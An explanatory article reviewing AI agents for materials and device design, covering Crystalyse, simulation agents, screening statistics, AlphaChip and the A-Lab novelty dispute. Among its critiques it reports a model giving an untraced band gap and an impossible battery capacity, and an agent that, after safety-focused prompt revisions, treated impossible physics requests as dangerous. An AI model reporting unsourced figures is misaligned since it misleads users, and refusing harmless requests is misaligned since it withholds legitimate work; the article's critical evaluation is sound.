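The user can choose among three modes. Creative mode generates about three structures per formula and usually answers within two minutes. Rigorous mode uses a stronger language model, generates at least 30 structures per formula, and takes two to five minutes. In adaptive mode, the agent decides how much checking a question needs as it works.

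Nduma and colleagues asked Crystalyse for five new stable compounds of potassium, yttrium, zirconium and oxygen. Its rigorous mode's best structure for K<sub>3</sub>Y<sub>3</sub>Zr<sub>3</sub>O<sub>12</sub> was 65 meV per atom above the hull. Its adaptive mode took less time and found a structure for the same formula at 51 meV per atom. Nduma and colleagues attribute the better result to adaptive mode's flexibility, but it could easily be luck, since they ran each mode only once and Chemeleon's structures vary at random. Crystalyse's own scale classes both structures as metastable, although the request was for stable compounds.

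Language models need SMACT because they judge formulas unreliably. Nduma and colleagues collected 1,500 compounds that laboratories have made and 587 that calculations place more than 500 meV per atom above the hull. SMACT accepted 87.1% of the real compounds and none of the unstable ones. GPT-4o, a 2024 model working without tools, accepted 70.9% of the real ones and 304 of the 587 unstable ones. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 89.4% when the same formulas had spaces between the elements, which suggests it was recognising familiar text more than reasoning about chemistry. Newer models may well do better. The unstable compounds that SMACT rejected were also easy cases. SMACT doesn't calculate energies, so it cannot distinguish a compound on the hull from one 100 meV above it if both have balanced charges.

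Crystalyse's most distinctive feature is its rule that every material property it reports must trace back to a tool call. The program records each number a tool returns, along with its unit, the tool's name, a timestamp and a code that identifies the output. Before the user sees an answer, a component called the render gate checks whether each reported property is in these records. The rule matters because language models readily produce plausible figures for properties that nobody has calculated.

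In tests on 50 prompts, the gate found no directly reported property without a source. This is encouraging, although with only 50 prompts the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. According to the paper's methods section, the gate currently logs violations without blocking them, although the abstract describes the rule as enforced. The result therefore reflects the language model's instructions and access to tools, and doesn't show how well the gate would block violations.

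Several of the paper's own examples also contain errors that such a rule misses. One gives diamond a "formation energy" of −7.96 eV per atom. Diamond is pure carbon, so its formation energy should be close to zero. The figure looks like the energy of diamond relative to separate carbon atoms. It came from a tool and passed the gate, but it is mislabeled.

Another example is a battery material, Na<sub>3</sub>NiMnFeO<sub>6</sub>, for which Crystalyse reported a capacity of 298 milliampere-hours per gram. Capacity depends on how many sodium atoms can leave the material. One mole of sodium carries 26,801 milliampere-hours of charge, and a mole of this compound weighs 334 grams, so removing all three sodium atoms gives

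3 × 26,801 ÷ 334 ≈ 241 milliampere-hours per gram

Capacity is usually calculated using the mass of the whole compound. On that basis, the reported capacity would require 3.7 sodium atoms from a formula that contains three. A check would have helped here, but the gate cannot yet track arithmetic that the language model does on a tool's output.

For the solar cell, Crystalyse recommended Cs<sub>2</sub>AgBiBr<sub>6</sub> and gave its band gap as 1.95 eV. None of its four tools calculates band gaps. The value agrees with a published measurement, so the language model probably reproduced it from its training data. That did no harm here because chemists already know this compound, but a new compound would have no published value to reproduce.

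Nduma and colleagues also wrote 28 prompts meant to make the agent fail by inviting it to invent numbers, design explosives or accept impossible requests such as a negative absolute temperature. The agent passed 57% at first. Revising its instructions to stress safety raised this to 71%, but the agent then treated physically impossible requests as dangerous. With the final instructions, it passed 86%. Because Nduma and colleagues revised the instructions in response to these same prompts, 86% probably overstates how well the agent would do on new ones.

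### Setting up the expensive calculations

Crystalyse does not run DFT. An agent that does must choose a functional, build the atomic structure, set the numerical precision and recover from failed runs. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a plausible result for the wrong problem.

In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery*, Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues (2025) had their system, MASTER, place single metal atoms on a copper surface, in some cases with a carbon monoxide molecule on top. One language model wrote code to build the structure, a second answered eight yes-or-no questions about the result, and a third accepted it or sent it back with comments. Experts judged 97.2% of the final structures correct, but only 47.8% of runs had succeeded at the first attempt. In one run, the first structure had two layers of copper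 instead of six and the second had the carbon monoxide upside down, though DFT would probably have returned an energy for both.

*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) found something similar for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. One task was to record heat flow to calculate thermal conductivity, which the dielectric search would need. Every script the agent submitted had correct syntax. The remaining errors either stopped the simulation or were silent, and a silent error can cause a bad candidate to be ranked first.

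Argonne National Laboratory's simulation agents also use LAMMPS. Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, divide the work among eleven agents. One builds the crystal, another finds and downloads an interatomic potential, others write the input and submit it to a computing cluster, and a reviewer agent repairs scripts that crash. For melting points, a model that can interpret images checks a picture of the atoms to see whether half the block has melted.

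The agents' results were almost identical to a human expert's on six metals, alloys and semiconductors, including gold, silicon and a nickel–copper alloy. But the expert used the crystal structures and potentials that the agents had chosen, and Vriza and colleagues say the potential affects the results more than anything else. The comparison therefore shows that the agents can operate the software correctly, but not whether they choose suitable physics, which Vriza and colleagues say still requires a human. Argonne National Laboratory nonetheless presents the system as a way for novices to run simulations that used to require experts, though novices are the least likely to notice an unsuitable potential.

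Specialised design seems to help with these choices. *El Agente Quntur* (Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared a quantum chemistry agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same language model for both. On 17 tasks involving molecules, expert graders gave the specialised agent an average of 90.5 out of 100 and Claude Code 61.7. The specialised agent reads software manuals and research papers before choosing a method. *El Agente Potente* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) divides routine work much as OptiMat Alloys does. The language model only plans and routes the work, while fixed code does the calculations and checks them. A separate coding mode handles unusual requests. The fixed code is easier to trust because someone can test it once and reuse it, whereas every new script needs checking.

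### Why one screen is not enough

Even when every calculation runs correctly, most of the candidates that pass a screen can be wrong. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 candidates truly qualify, and that a fast screen passes 90% of the good ones and only 2% of the rest:

- good candidates passed: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- bad candidates passed: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200

The agent now has a list of about 209 candidates, of which 9 are good. The screen is right about 98% of the time, but 96% of the candidates on its list are bad because bad candidates were so much more common to begin with. A laboratory that made the listed candidates in random order would need to make about 21 on average to find a good one.

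This is the reason for a second, slower check. If the fast screen takes ten seconds per candidate and DFT takes ten hours, running DFT on everything would take 100,000 hours. Running the screen first takes 28 hours, and DFT on the 209 survivors takes about 2,090, so the two steps together take about a fiftieth of the time. If DFT also passes 90% of the good candidates and 2% of the bad ones, about 8 good and 4 bad remain, which makes two-thirds of the final list good.

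That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an interatomic potential shares many of DFT's errors. If half of the 200 bad candidates had passed the first check because of an error that DFT also makes, DFT would pass those 100 too. The final list would have about 8 good candidates and 102 bad ones, and all of them would seem to be confirmed by DFT. A different functional might catch some of the bad candidates, and a measurement on a real sample would catch more.

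Requiring several properties at once makes good candidates rarer. In a simple example, one in ten of the 10,000 candidates conducts heat well enough, one in ten has a low enough permittivity and one in ten is stable. If heat conduction were the only requirement, 1,000 candidates would qualify, and 83% of those listed by a screen with the same error rates would be good. If all three properties are required and they are unrelated, only 10 candidates qualify, and 96% of those listed are bad, as before. Testing each property separately would remove more of the bad candidates, but if each test loses 10% of the good ones, only about 7 of the 10 survive all three. The properties wanted in the dielectric also tend to conflict, so there may be fewer than 10 to find.

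DREAMS, for example, used simple rules to cut 64,071 frameworks to 6,999. It then ran a quick simulation and kept the 638 that had low attraction to water, sufficient attraction to carbon dioxide and a preference for carbon dioxide over nitrogen. A slower simulation of the gas mixture reduced these to 11. The quick simulation ruled out CALF-20 because it attracts too much water, and Chen and colleagues kept it in the later comparisons only as a benchmark. Their simulations suggest that it works well up to about 70% relative humidity and fails in saturated gas. Rejecting it was therefore defensible for this use, but would have deprived a user with slightly drier gas of a material that already works.

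The ranking of the surviving candidates depended heavily on the measure. A framework labelled YIWBEN ranked fifth for the purity of the captured gas but first for energy use and productivity. Calculation can't settle which measure matters most, so if the user hasn't specified this, the language model ends up choosing.

### From a ranked list to an experiment

A list of structures doesn't include instructions for making them. In its reports, Crystalyse estimates synthesizability from the energy above the hull, which gives little indication of which powders to mix or how long to heat them. A language model can propose a recipe by analogy with published ones. This approach probably works best for compounds that resemble familiar ones.

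Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *AI Speeds Selective and High-Yield Recovery of Critical Minerals from Industrial Waste* describes a working version of this step for a different problem, separating valuable elements from old magnets and oilfield wastewater. Within a day, agents used published papers to plan 96 simultaneous experiments, including the chemicals, mixing order and timing. A robot ran the experiments, people prepared the samples for analysis, and the software used the results to plan a second round of 96 if the first needed improvement. Separation chemistry has a large literature and quick experiments, whereas a new ceramic may have little published work to draw on and a single firing can take days.

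The simplest way for an agent to learn from a result is to add it to the text that the language model reads before its next decision, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The system can also retrain a surrogate on the new measurement or update a generator through reinforcement learning, as SPARC does. These changes last beyond the session, but they generally require many more results.

MASTER uses the simplest method. Rothfarb and colleagues gave it a target range for how strongly a metal atom should bind carbon monoxide, which affects how well the metal works as a catalyst. It could choose from 28 metals in two settings, a copper surface and a sheet of carbon containing nitrogen. The language model, GPT-5, picked a metal, received its binding energy and picked again until one fell within the range. The most successful arrangement on copper used one agent to draw up a shortlist and another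 to rank it. Two agents proposing metals independently, with a third to settle disagreements, did no better than a single agent.

The headline result is that MASTER needed up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error. Here, trial and error means drawing metals at random without repeating any, which is a weak opponent. The 90% also appears to compare how long each method takes to become certain of success. On the copper surface, three to five of the 28 metals fell within each range, so a random search could in the worst case need 24 to 26 draws. On average, though, it would need only

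(28 + 1) ÷ (number of correct metals + 1) = 4.8 to 7.3 draws

For the weakest-binding range, a single agent on GPT-5's highest reasoning setting averaged 2.6 draws. That is a reduction of roughly half to two-thirds, which is still useful when each draw requires two DFT runs.

Some of that saving comes from GPT-5's prior knowledge of metals. Rothfarb and colleagues also told one agent to ignore chemistry and choose at random, but it still favoured heavy metals such as iridium and osmium, which bind carbon monoxide strongly. As a result, it beat every other agent when the target was strong binding but did worse than random draws when the target was weak binding.

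The tests used binding energies that Rothfarb and colleagues had already calculated for all 28 metals. With so few metals, a researcher could calculate every energy without an agent. The savings would matter much more in a search among millions of compounds, but there the language model would have less published chemistry to guide its first guesses.

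## How does designing a device differ from designing a material?

A search for a material ends with a composition and a crystal structure. A device designer usually starts with materials that factories can already process, and chooses their shapes, positions and connections. For a radio filter, that means deciding where the metal goes. For a processor, it means arranging hundreds of memory blocks and up to millions of small logic cells so that the wires between them stay short.

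A device is generally easier to check on a computer than a new material, because physicists often know the governing equations and manufacturers tell designers what they can make. But these checks apply to the device as drawn, and the real one has slightly different dimensions, heats up, wears out and sits next to other parts.

### Solving known equations

Filters, antennas and optical components obey Maxwell's equations, which describe electric and magnetic fields. A solver divides the device into small cells and calculates the field in each. An engineer can shrink the cells and rerun the solver until the answer stops changing. Most of the remaining error comes from the inputs, such as the thickness of a layer. In density functional theory (DFT), by contrast, finer numerical settings don't remove the error caused by the approximate functional.

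The equations also help with the search. Suppose a layout has 4,096 small squares, or pixels, each with or without metal. Testing each pixel's effect on performance separately would take 4,096 extra simulations. The *adjoint method* needs only one extra simulation, in which the solver in effect runs the device backwards from its output. Combining the forward and backward fields gives the effect of a small change at every pixel at once.

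Some devices are harder to simulate accurately. Circuit simulators model transistors with formulas that engineers have fitted to measurements from one manufacturing process. The turbulent flame in a rocket engine is too complicated to simulate in full, so an agent that designs engines depends on approximations, much as a materials agent depends on DFT.

### A filter from specification to measurement

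Suppose an agent has to design a filter for a silicon chip that passes signals between 29.5 and 30.5 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) and blocks the rest. With invented numbers, the work might go as follows:

1. The agent writes the specification: at least half the power must get through inside the band, and at most 1% at 25 and 35 GHz. The check is whether any filter of the permitted size could do this, since small, sharply tuned filters lose a lot of power in their metal.
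2. A generator proposes metal patterns, and a surrogate predicts how each behaves. The check is conservation of energy. The power coming out of a filter cannot exceed the power going in, but a learned surrogate may predict that it does.
3. A Maxwell solver simulates the best patterns. The check is to repeat the run with smaller cells.
4. A *design-rule check* compares every shape in the layout with the factory's limits, such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap it can reliably make.
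5. Another program works out which circuit the drawn metal actually forms and compares it with the intended circuit. This catches missing connections and accidental short circuits.
6. The agent simulates the filter together with the amplifier and wiring around it. The check is whether it still works at the extremes of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing that the factory tells designers to expect.
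7. The factory makes the chip, and an engineer measures it. The checks are to calibrate the instrument on parts with known behaviour, subtract the effect of the contact pads, and test several chips from different parts of the wafer.

Design rules come in a process design kit, a set of files that a chip factory gives its customers. A kit from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was available for the work in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (2026). The rules are especially useful for generated layouts, which can contain shapes no engineer would draw. Two metal pixels that touch only at a corner may or may not end up connected, so a design-rule check would normally reject them. A new compound has no comparable rules because nobody has made it often enough to write them.

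A layout that passes step 4 is one the factory can probably make. It may still be a useless filter, and passing every simulation doesn't guarantee a good one either. A filter's frequency falls with the square root of the permittivity around it. If the insulator's permittivity is 5% higher than the simulation assumed, the centre of the band moves to

30 ÷ √1.05 ≈ 29.3 GHz

which is outside the band the filter was meant to pass. The solver did nothing wrong here, because it solved the right equations with a wrong input.

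Variation between chips can make some of them fail even if the average is exactly on target. If the centre frequency has a standard deviation of 0.3 GHz and the product can tolerate an error of 0.3 GHz either way, about 32% of the chips will fail. An optimiser that scores only the nominal design gives no credit to designs that are less sensitive to this variation.

Heat is harder to predict because much of it comes from elsewhere on the chip. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so a filter that runs 80 degrees hotter than expected has roughly 30% more resistance in its wires and loses more of the signal. Over years of use, current can also push metal atoms along a wire until it thins or breaks, which is one reason manufacturers run separate reliability tests. Metal next to the filter also disturbs its fields. Simulating the whole chip at once, including heat and ageing, would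 usually take far too long, so engineers leave margins instead. A program that optimises aggressively tends to use up those margins.

### Millimetre-wave and photonic circuits

Inverse design of devices is older than language-model agents, and some of the resulting devices have been through step 7. Jelena Vučković's group at Stanford published an early example in 2015, a piece of silicon 2.8 micrometres square that sends two wavelengths of infrared light to different outputs. Its layout is an irregular pattern that few people would think to draw. The measured loss was about 2 decibels, so roughly 63% of the light got through.

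In a 2024 paper in Nature Communications, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras applied a similar approach to millimetre-wave chips, which handle radio signals above about 30 GHz. They trained a neural network to predict how irregular metal patterns behave, then searched for patterns that met a target. The search took minutes, whereas designers usually pick a familiar shape and adjust it by hand. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites an amplifier from the same Princeton group, led by Kaushik Sengupta. The amplifier's maximum output power varies by no more than a factor of two from 30 to 94 GHz, which is a very wide band. It is a real silicon–germanium circuit, so this evidence is much stronger than a simulated result.

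The group has since automated more of the circuit. *K-TRAIL* lists a 2025 paper on amplifiers between 30 and 120 GHz that combines inverse design with reinforcement learning, and a 2026 paper on low-noise amplifiers whose method lets the designer choose a style anywhere from classical to "non-intuitive". The choice matters because an engineer who recognises the parts of a circuit can often work out why a sample doesn't work as intended, but can do little with an irregular pattern except simulate it again.

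Newer generators handle more complicated layouts. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model to design two-layer copper parts on a circuit board 8 millimetres square. Each layer has 64 × 64 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be metal or empty, one layer would have 2<sup>4096</sup> possible patterns, or about 10<sup>1233</sup>. The user doesn't have to specify all of the wanted behaviour, and the model returns candidates within seconds.

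Dreossi and colleagues report that their designs miss the requested values by 0.77 decibels on average, or about 19% in power. But a surrogate model predicted how those designs would behave, so the figure leaves out the surrogate's own error. A Maxwell solver could remove most of that doubt without anyone making a board, an advantage that designers of new compounds generally lack.

Language-model agents have mostly worked on other parts of the job. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* cites MenTeR, a 2025 system in which several agents write a *netlist* for a radio circuit. A netlist records which components connect to which, but not where the metal goes. The same paper cites RFBench (2026), which uses a simulator to test models on layouts. The question in the paper's title is sensible, because a model that cannot recognise the circuit in a pattern is poorly placed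 to correct it. These efforts fall within the first six steps above. Specialised search programs produced the Princeton amplifier and the Stanford device, so their measurements are not evidence that a language model can do the same.

### The dispute over Google's chip placement

A processor's large blocks are called macros, and most of them are memory. Somebody has to position them before software can place the small logic cells and route the wires. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reported that a reinforcement-learning program at Google, later named AlphaChip, positioned the macros in under six hours and matched or beat human experts. AlphaChip contains no language model, but the argument over it is the best available example of how hard it is to show that an automated designer beats the alternatives.

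AlphaChip places macros on a grid one at a time. A simpler program then adds the logic cells in clusters, and AlphaChip receives a score called the proxy cost, which in recent tests was

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

A lower score is better, and each term in the score is a quick estimate. The chip's real power use and whether its signals arrive on time become clear only after other software has placed every cell and routed every wire.

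*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares Google's method with three others. The first was manual design by a production team, which had refined its layout over several weeks. The second was RePlAce, an academic placement program. The third was simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and keeps the improvements, but accepts some harmful ones early on to avoid getting stuck.

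Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that these comparisons were unfair and that nobody could repeat them. Google gave results for five blocks of its own chips but did not release the blocks or say how many macros they contained. It also left its annealing code out of the public release. The six hours excluded training time on 20 earlier blocks. RePlAce, which is meant for circuits with millions of separate cells, was run on clustered cells. Markov also cites an independent 2023 test by a University of California San Diego team, in which annealing and commercial software both beat Google's code.

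Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean reply in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team did not run their method properly. The team then repeated its tests for *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised late 2025).

| Objection from Goldie and colleagues | What Cheng and colleagues did in the new tests |
|---|---|
| The program had no training on earlier chips | Used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, and also tried training their own |
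| Only 26 processes gathered experience, against Google's 512 | Raised the number to 256 and allowed longer runs |
| Only 8 graphics processors, against 16 | Kept 8, but matched the amount of data per training update |
| Training stopped too early | Doubled the recommended number of training rounds and retried runs that failed |
| The test chips used old 45- and 12-nanometre technology | Added Google's one public 7-nanometre test case and an academic 7-nanometre design kit |

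The results did not change much. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine combinations of circuit and technology, and shorter final wiring in seven. To lay out one processor, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, 24 times the 896 that annealing used. Human layouts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the two larger designs.

Pre-training did make an important difference when Cheng and colleagues enlarged Google's public test circuit fourfold. AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch, but the pre-trained version succeeded. Simulated annealing still produced about 12% less wiring than the pre-trained version, and took 10 hours instead of 189.

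AlphaChip looked better on timing, with a smaller total delay from late signals in five or six of the nine combinations (six in the paper's text, five in its table). However, timing varies so much between runs that a single comparison means little. For one small processor, the main table gives a total delay of 105 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 141 for annealing. Cheng and colleagues ran annealing on this circuit with ten different random seeds, and 141 was the worst result. The average was 94, which would have reversed the comparison. AlphaChip varied even more when trained from scratch, from 60 to 355 nanoseconds over nine runs.

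The proxy cost may be a poor guide to layout quality. Among 30 fairly good layouts of that processor, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.09 between proxy cost and total delay. Given two layouts, the one with the lower proxy cost had better timing about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Goldie and colleagues call an earlier version of this study flawed. The proxy may still be good for rejecting terrible layouts, which the 30 did not include, but an optimiser mostly chooses among good ones.

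Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is that it uses the layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of Google's AI processors, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. They say the chip team took a long time to trust the method, and it's hard to believe that Google would knowingly harm such valuable chips to defend a paper. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

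This is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that they are better than the alternatives, because nobody has published results for the same chip with its macros placed by annealing or the best commercial tool. In a blind internal comparison at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties. Goldie and colleagues say software licences prevent them from publishing such comparisons in full. The licences would not stop Google from publishing AlphaChip's own scores on public circuits, but Google and DeepMind did not provide any benchmark results when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

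Both sides have interests in the outcome. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and had co-written one of the studies he reviewed. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a chip-design company, Ricursive Intelligence (2026), which announced a valuation of $4 billion in January. Nature investigated the original paper and in 2024 decided not to retract it, but published an addendum. The decision did not settle which method places macros best.

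On the public evidence, well-tuned annealing is at least as good as AlphaChip and uses much less computing. AlphaChip may do better on Google's own blocks, with more computing and more training examples, but outsiders cannot check. To find out, someone would have to run each method several times on the same public circuits, with the best known settings and a stated computing budget that includes pre-training, and then compare the fully routed designs, which can be done without manufacturing them.

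According to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks, and Goldie has described a future in which designing a chip takes a week. A whole-chip method will be even harder to compare fairly with others, because fewer programs attempt the same task.

### Rockets and engines

Rocket design, like circuit design, gives a language model a fast simulator and clear targets. *LLMs for Engineering* (2025) connected language models to RocketPy, a program that simulates a rocket's flight. The tasks, based on a student rocketry competition, involved reaching a set altitude, landing close to a target, keeping the structure intact and limiting the cost. The models started with good engineering knowledge but struggled to improve their designs after seeing the simulated flights.

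The paper also reports training models by reinforcement learning in the simulator. This addresses the weakness directly, but it also gives the model many chances to learn the simulator's errors. Small errors matter in rocketry. Without air resistance, a rocket's coasting height grows with the square of its speed when the motor stops, so a rocket that should coast up 3,000 metres but is moving 2% too fast at that point would climb about 120 metres too high. Real motors and wind vary, so hitting the target altitude exactly in simulation does not show that an agent would win the competition.

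The best-known example among engines that have been built and fired uses a different kind of software. In June 2024, LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, test-fired a small rocket engine that its program Noyron had designed. The 3D-printed copper engine burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and had a design thrust of 5 kilonewtons, enough to lift about half a tonne. LEAP 71 reported that it ran successfully, including a 12-second burn. In December 2024, the company fired an aerospike engine, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike.

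Noyron is a rule-based program, not a language model. Engineers write rules and formulas for nozzles, cooling channels and the limits of 3D printing, and the program applies them to each new specification. An engineer can therefore trace a bad dimension to the rule that produced it. But Noyron can use only the knowledge that people have written into it.

Firing a printed copper rocket engine tests several effects that simulations model separately or poorly. The gas reaches roughly 3,000 °C, while copper melts at 1,085 °C, so fuel flowing through channels in the wall has to carry the heat away. Printed channels are rough inside, which changes the flow and the cooling. If the cooling is much weaker than predicted, the wall melts within seconds. A short firing is a much weaker test of slow damage, such as cracks that grow each time the engine heats up and cools down.

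### Qumus and the graphene transistor

An agent can also build the device. *Qumus* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Princeton system in which language models control a small robotic laboratory for materials a few atoms thick. One such material is graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, which people traditionally make by peeling graphite with sticky tape. Qumus peels the tape with a motor, presses it onto silicon chips, and searches the chips under a microscope for useful flakes.

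A lead agent plans the work and passes tasks to other agents, which search past experiments, check the stock, lay out devices and run the machines. A user asked the system, "Can you give me a graphene transistor?" It already had graphene flakes but no hexagonal boron nitride, an insulator that protects graphene, so it made some. It then chose two flakes, worked out how to position them, picked them up with a sticky polymer stamp and placed them on metal contacts. This took about 90 minutes and involved 30 steps and 18 decisions, all without human intervention.

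However, people had already made the metal contacts using electron-beam lithography, etching and metal deposition, which are demanding steps in building a small transistor. They had also mounted the raw crystals on labelled slides, trained the vision software and written the basic functions that move each machine. The language models combine these functions into longer procedures. Shi and colleagues say that making a graphene flake, a simpler task, requires people to supply only raw materials and electricity; for the transistor, people also supplied a chip with finished electrodes.

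The design work was also narrow. Ordinary optimisation code shifted and rotated images of the flakes until the graphene touched the contacts and the insulator covered the graphene. These are geometric checks, similar to design rules. The request set no value for current, switching or speed, and Qumus did not simulate any of them.

Qumus's ability to recover from mistakes is more impressive. During one run, a researcher removed a chip without telling the system, which detected the loss through its cameras and made another. A language model then mislabelled boron nitride as graphene. Qumus found that its records still contained no boron nitride and ran the process again. This check worked because no boron nitride was already in stock. If an older flake had been there, the false label might have stayed in the database and spoiled a later device.

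In another test, a user asked for a graphene flake larger than 200 square micrometres. Qumus varied the temperature, heating time, number of presses and peeling speed, and succeeded on the fifth attempt, after more than four hours. AZoM, a materials science news site, gives the flake's size as 245 square micrometres. Shi and colleagues credit the agent's reasoning, but peeling graphite depends on luck as well as technique, and the first attempt had only just missed the target. To tell whether the reasoning helped, they would need to repeat the search many times and compare the results with searches that reused the first recipe for every attempt.

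The transistor also lacks the final check, an electrical measurement. Shi and colleagues show only a microscope image of the finished stack and a diagram of how it should work. A basic test would apply a voltage to the silicon underneath and check whether the current through the graphene changes. A torn flake or dirt trapped at a contact could prevent this, and the image might not show either fault. Qumus has built the structure of a transistor, which is a real achievement for a robot, but nobody has yet reported that the device works.

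## Which materials proposed by AI have been made and measured?

Laboratories have made dozens of materials that AI programs selected or proposed, but have measured a target property in only a few of them. None of the materials below outperforms one already in use, and several turned out to be known compounds.

| Case | Furthest stage reached | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| 36 powders from the A-Lab in Berkeley | Made | Critics say none was |
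| TaCr<sub>2</sub>O<sub>6</sub>, from Microsoft's MatterGen | Stiffness measured | A disordered form dates from 1971 |
| Six rhenium compounds, from the agent ElementsClaw | Superconductivity measured | In part; most are close relatives of known superconductors |
| YRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub> and the similar LuRu<sub>3</sub>B<sub>2</sub>, from machine-learning screens | Superconductivity measured in both and reproduced in the first | The superconductivity was |
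| YBaMnFeO<sub>5</sub>, from Claude agents | Computed | Apparently |
| KV[Cr(CN)<sub>6</sub>], from Claude agents | Made in 1999, but the wanted property is only computed | No |

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023, a team in Berkeley, California, reported in Nature that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had made 41 "novel" compounds from 58 targets in 17 days (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*). The team chose targets that the Materials Project placed on the hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, and cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who later co-founded Periodic Labs, was a co-author.

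For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes based on similar known materials. A second model chose the heating temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program proposed new recipes using the reactions the laboratory had already observed.

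This last program searched for recipes that would not stall before reaching the target. Powders usually react in pairs and form intermediate compounds before the target. If an intermediate is nearly as stable as the target, little energy remains to drive the final reaction, which may be far too slow. One route to CaFe<sub>2</sub>P<sub>2</sub>O<sub>9</sub> passed through intermediates that left only 8 meV per atom. The program found another that left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

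The A-Lab chose the recipes, but people and databases supplied the targets. The lab did not measure any useful property of the powders, so even by the team's original account, the compounds had only reached the "made" stage. The evidence that they had reached it was almost entirely X-ray patterns.

### How disorder makes a known compound look new

The peaks in a diffraction pattern appear at angles where the X-rays scattered by neighbouring planes of atoms reinforce each other. For planes a distance *d* apart and X-rays of wavelength *λ*, this happens at the angle *θ* given by

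*λ* = 2*d* sin *θ*

The usual copper X-ray tube emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so planes 2 ångströms apart give a peak at a *θ* of about 22.6°. The peak positions depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and the heights on which atoms sit where.

To identify a powder, a chemist usually guesses its structure and calculates the whole diffraction pattern that structure should produce. In Rietveld refinement, a program then adjusts the dimensions of the repeating unit, the positions of the atoms and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good fit means the guess is consistent with the data, but another structure may fit equally well. Compounds that nobody is known to have made have no earlier measurements to compare with, so the A-Lab simulated their patterns from computed structures.

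Computed structures are nearly always ordered, meaning that each position in the repeating unit holds one element. In many real crystals, two elements share a position at random. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, note that about half the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals have some disorder of this kind.

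The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be almost identical. Take a crystal in which elements A and B strictly alternate. The alternation produces extra, weaker peaks, whose height relative to the main peaks is roughly

((electrons in A − electrons in B) ÷ (electrons in A + electrons in B))²

If A and B swap places at random, every position scatters like the average of the two, and the extra peaks disappear. For molybdenum (42 electrons) and iridium (77), the formula gives about 9%, so a careful chemist would notice their absence. For iron (26) and cobalt (27), it gives about 0.04%, which an ordinary instrument cannot distinguish from noise.

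Disorder is common because heat favours it. Mixing equal numbers of two kinds of atom completely at random lowers the free energy by

*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

for each mixed atom, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1000 °C this is about 76 meV. Unless the ordered arrangement is lower in energy by more than that, the furnace will tend to produce the disordered one.

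A known compound can look new as a result. For example, a chemist may have reported a disordered oxide in 1970, while a database of calculations lists only an ordered version, with no link to the old paper. A robot that tries to make the ordered version will probably make the 1970 oxide instead. The software then fits the ordered structure to the diffraction pattern, finds good agreement and records the oxide as a new compound.

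### The reanalysis and the correction

Leeman and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's diffraction data in 2024 and concluded that it had made no new materials. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues' summary of the reanalysis, about two-thirds of the reported compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ones, and chemists had already reported most of the rest.

In a 2026 correction, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then went through the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The manual analysis confirmed 36 of the 40 and left four inconclusive, because other known phases could explain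 the same patterns.

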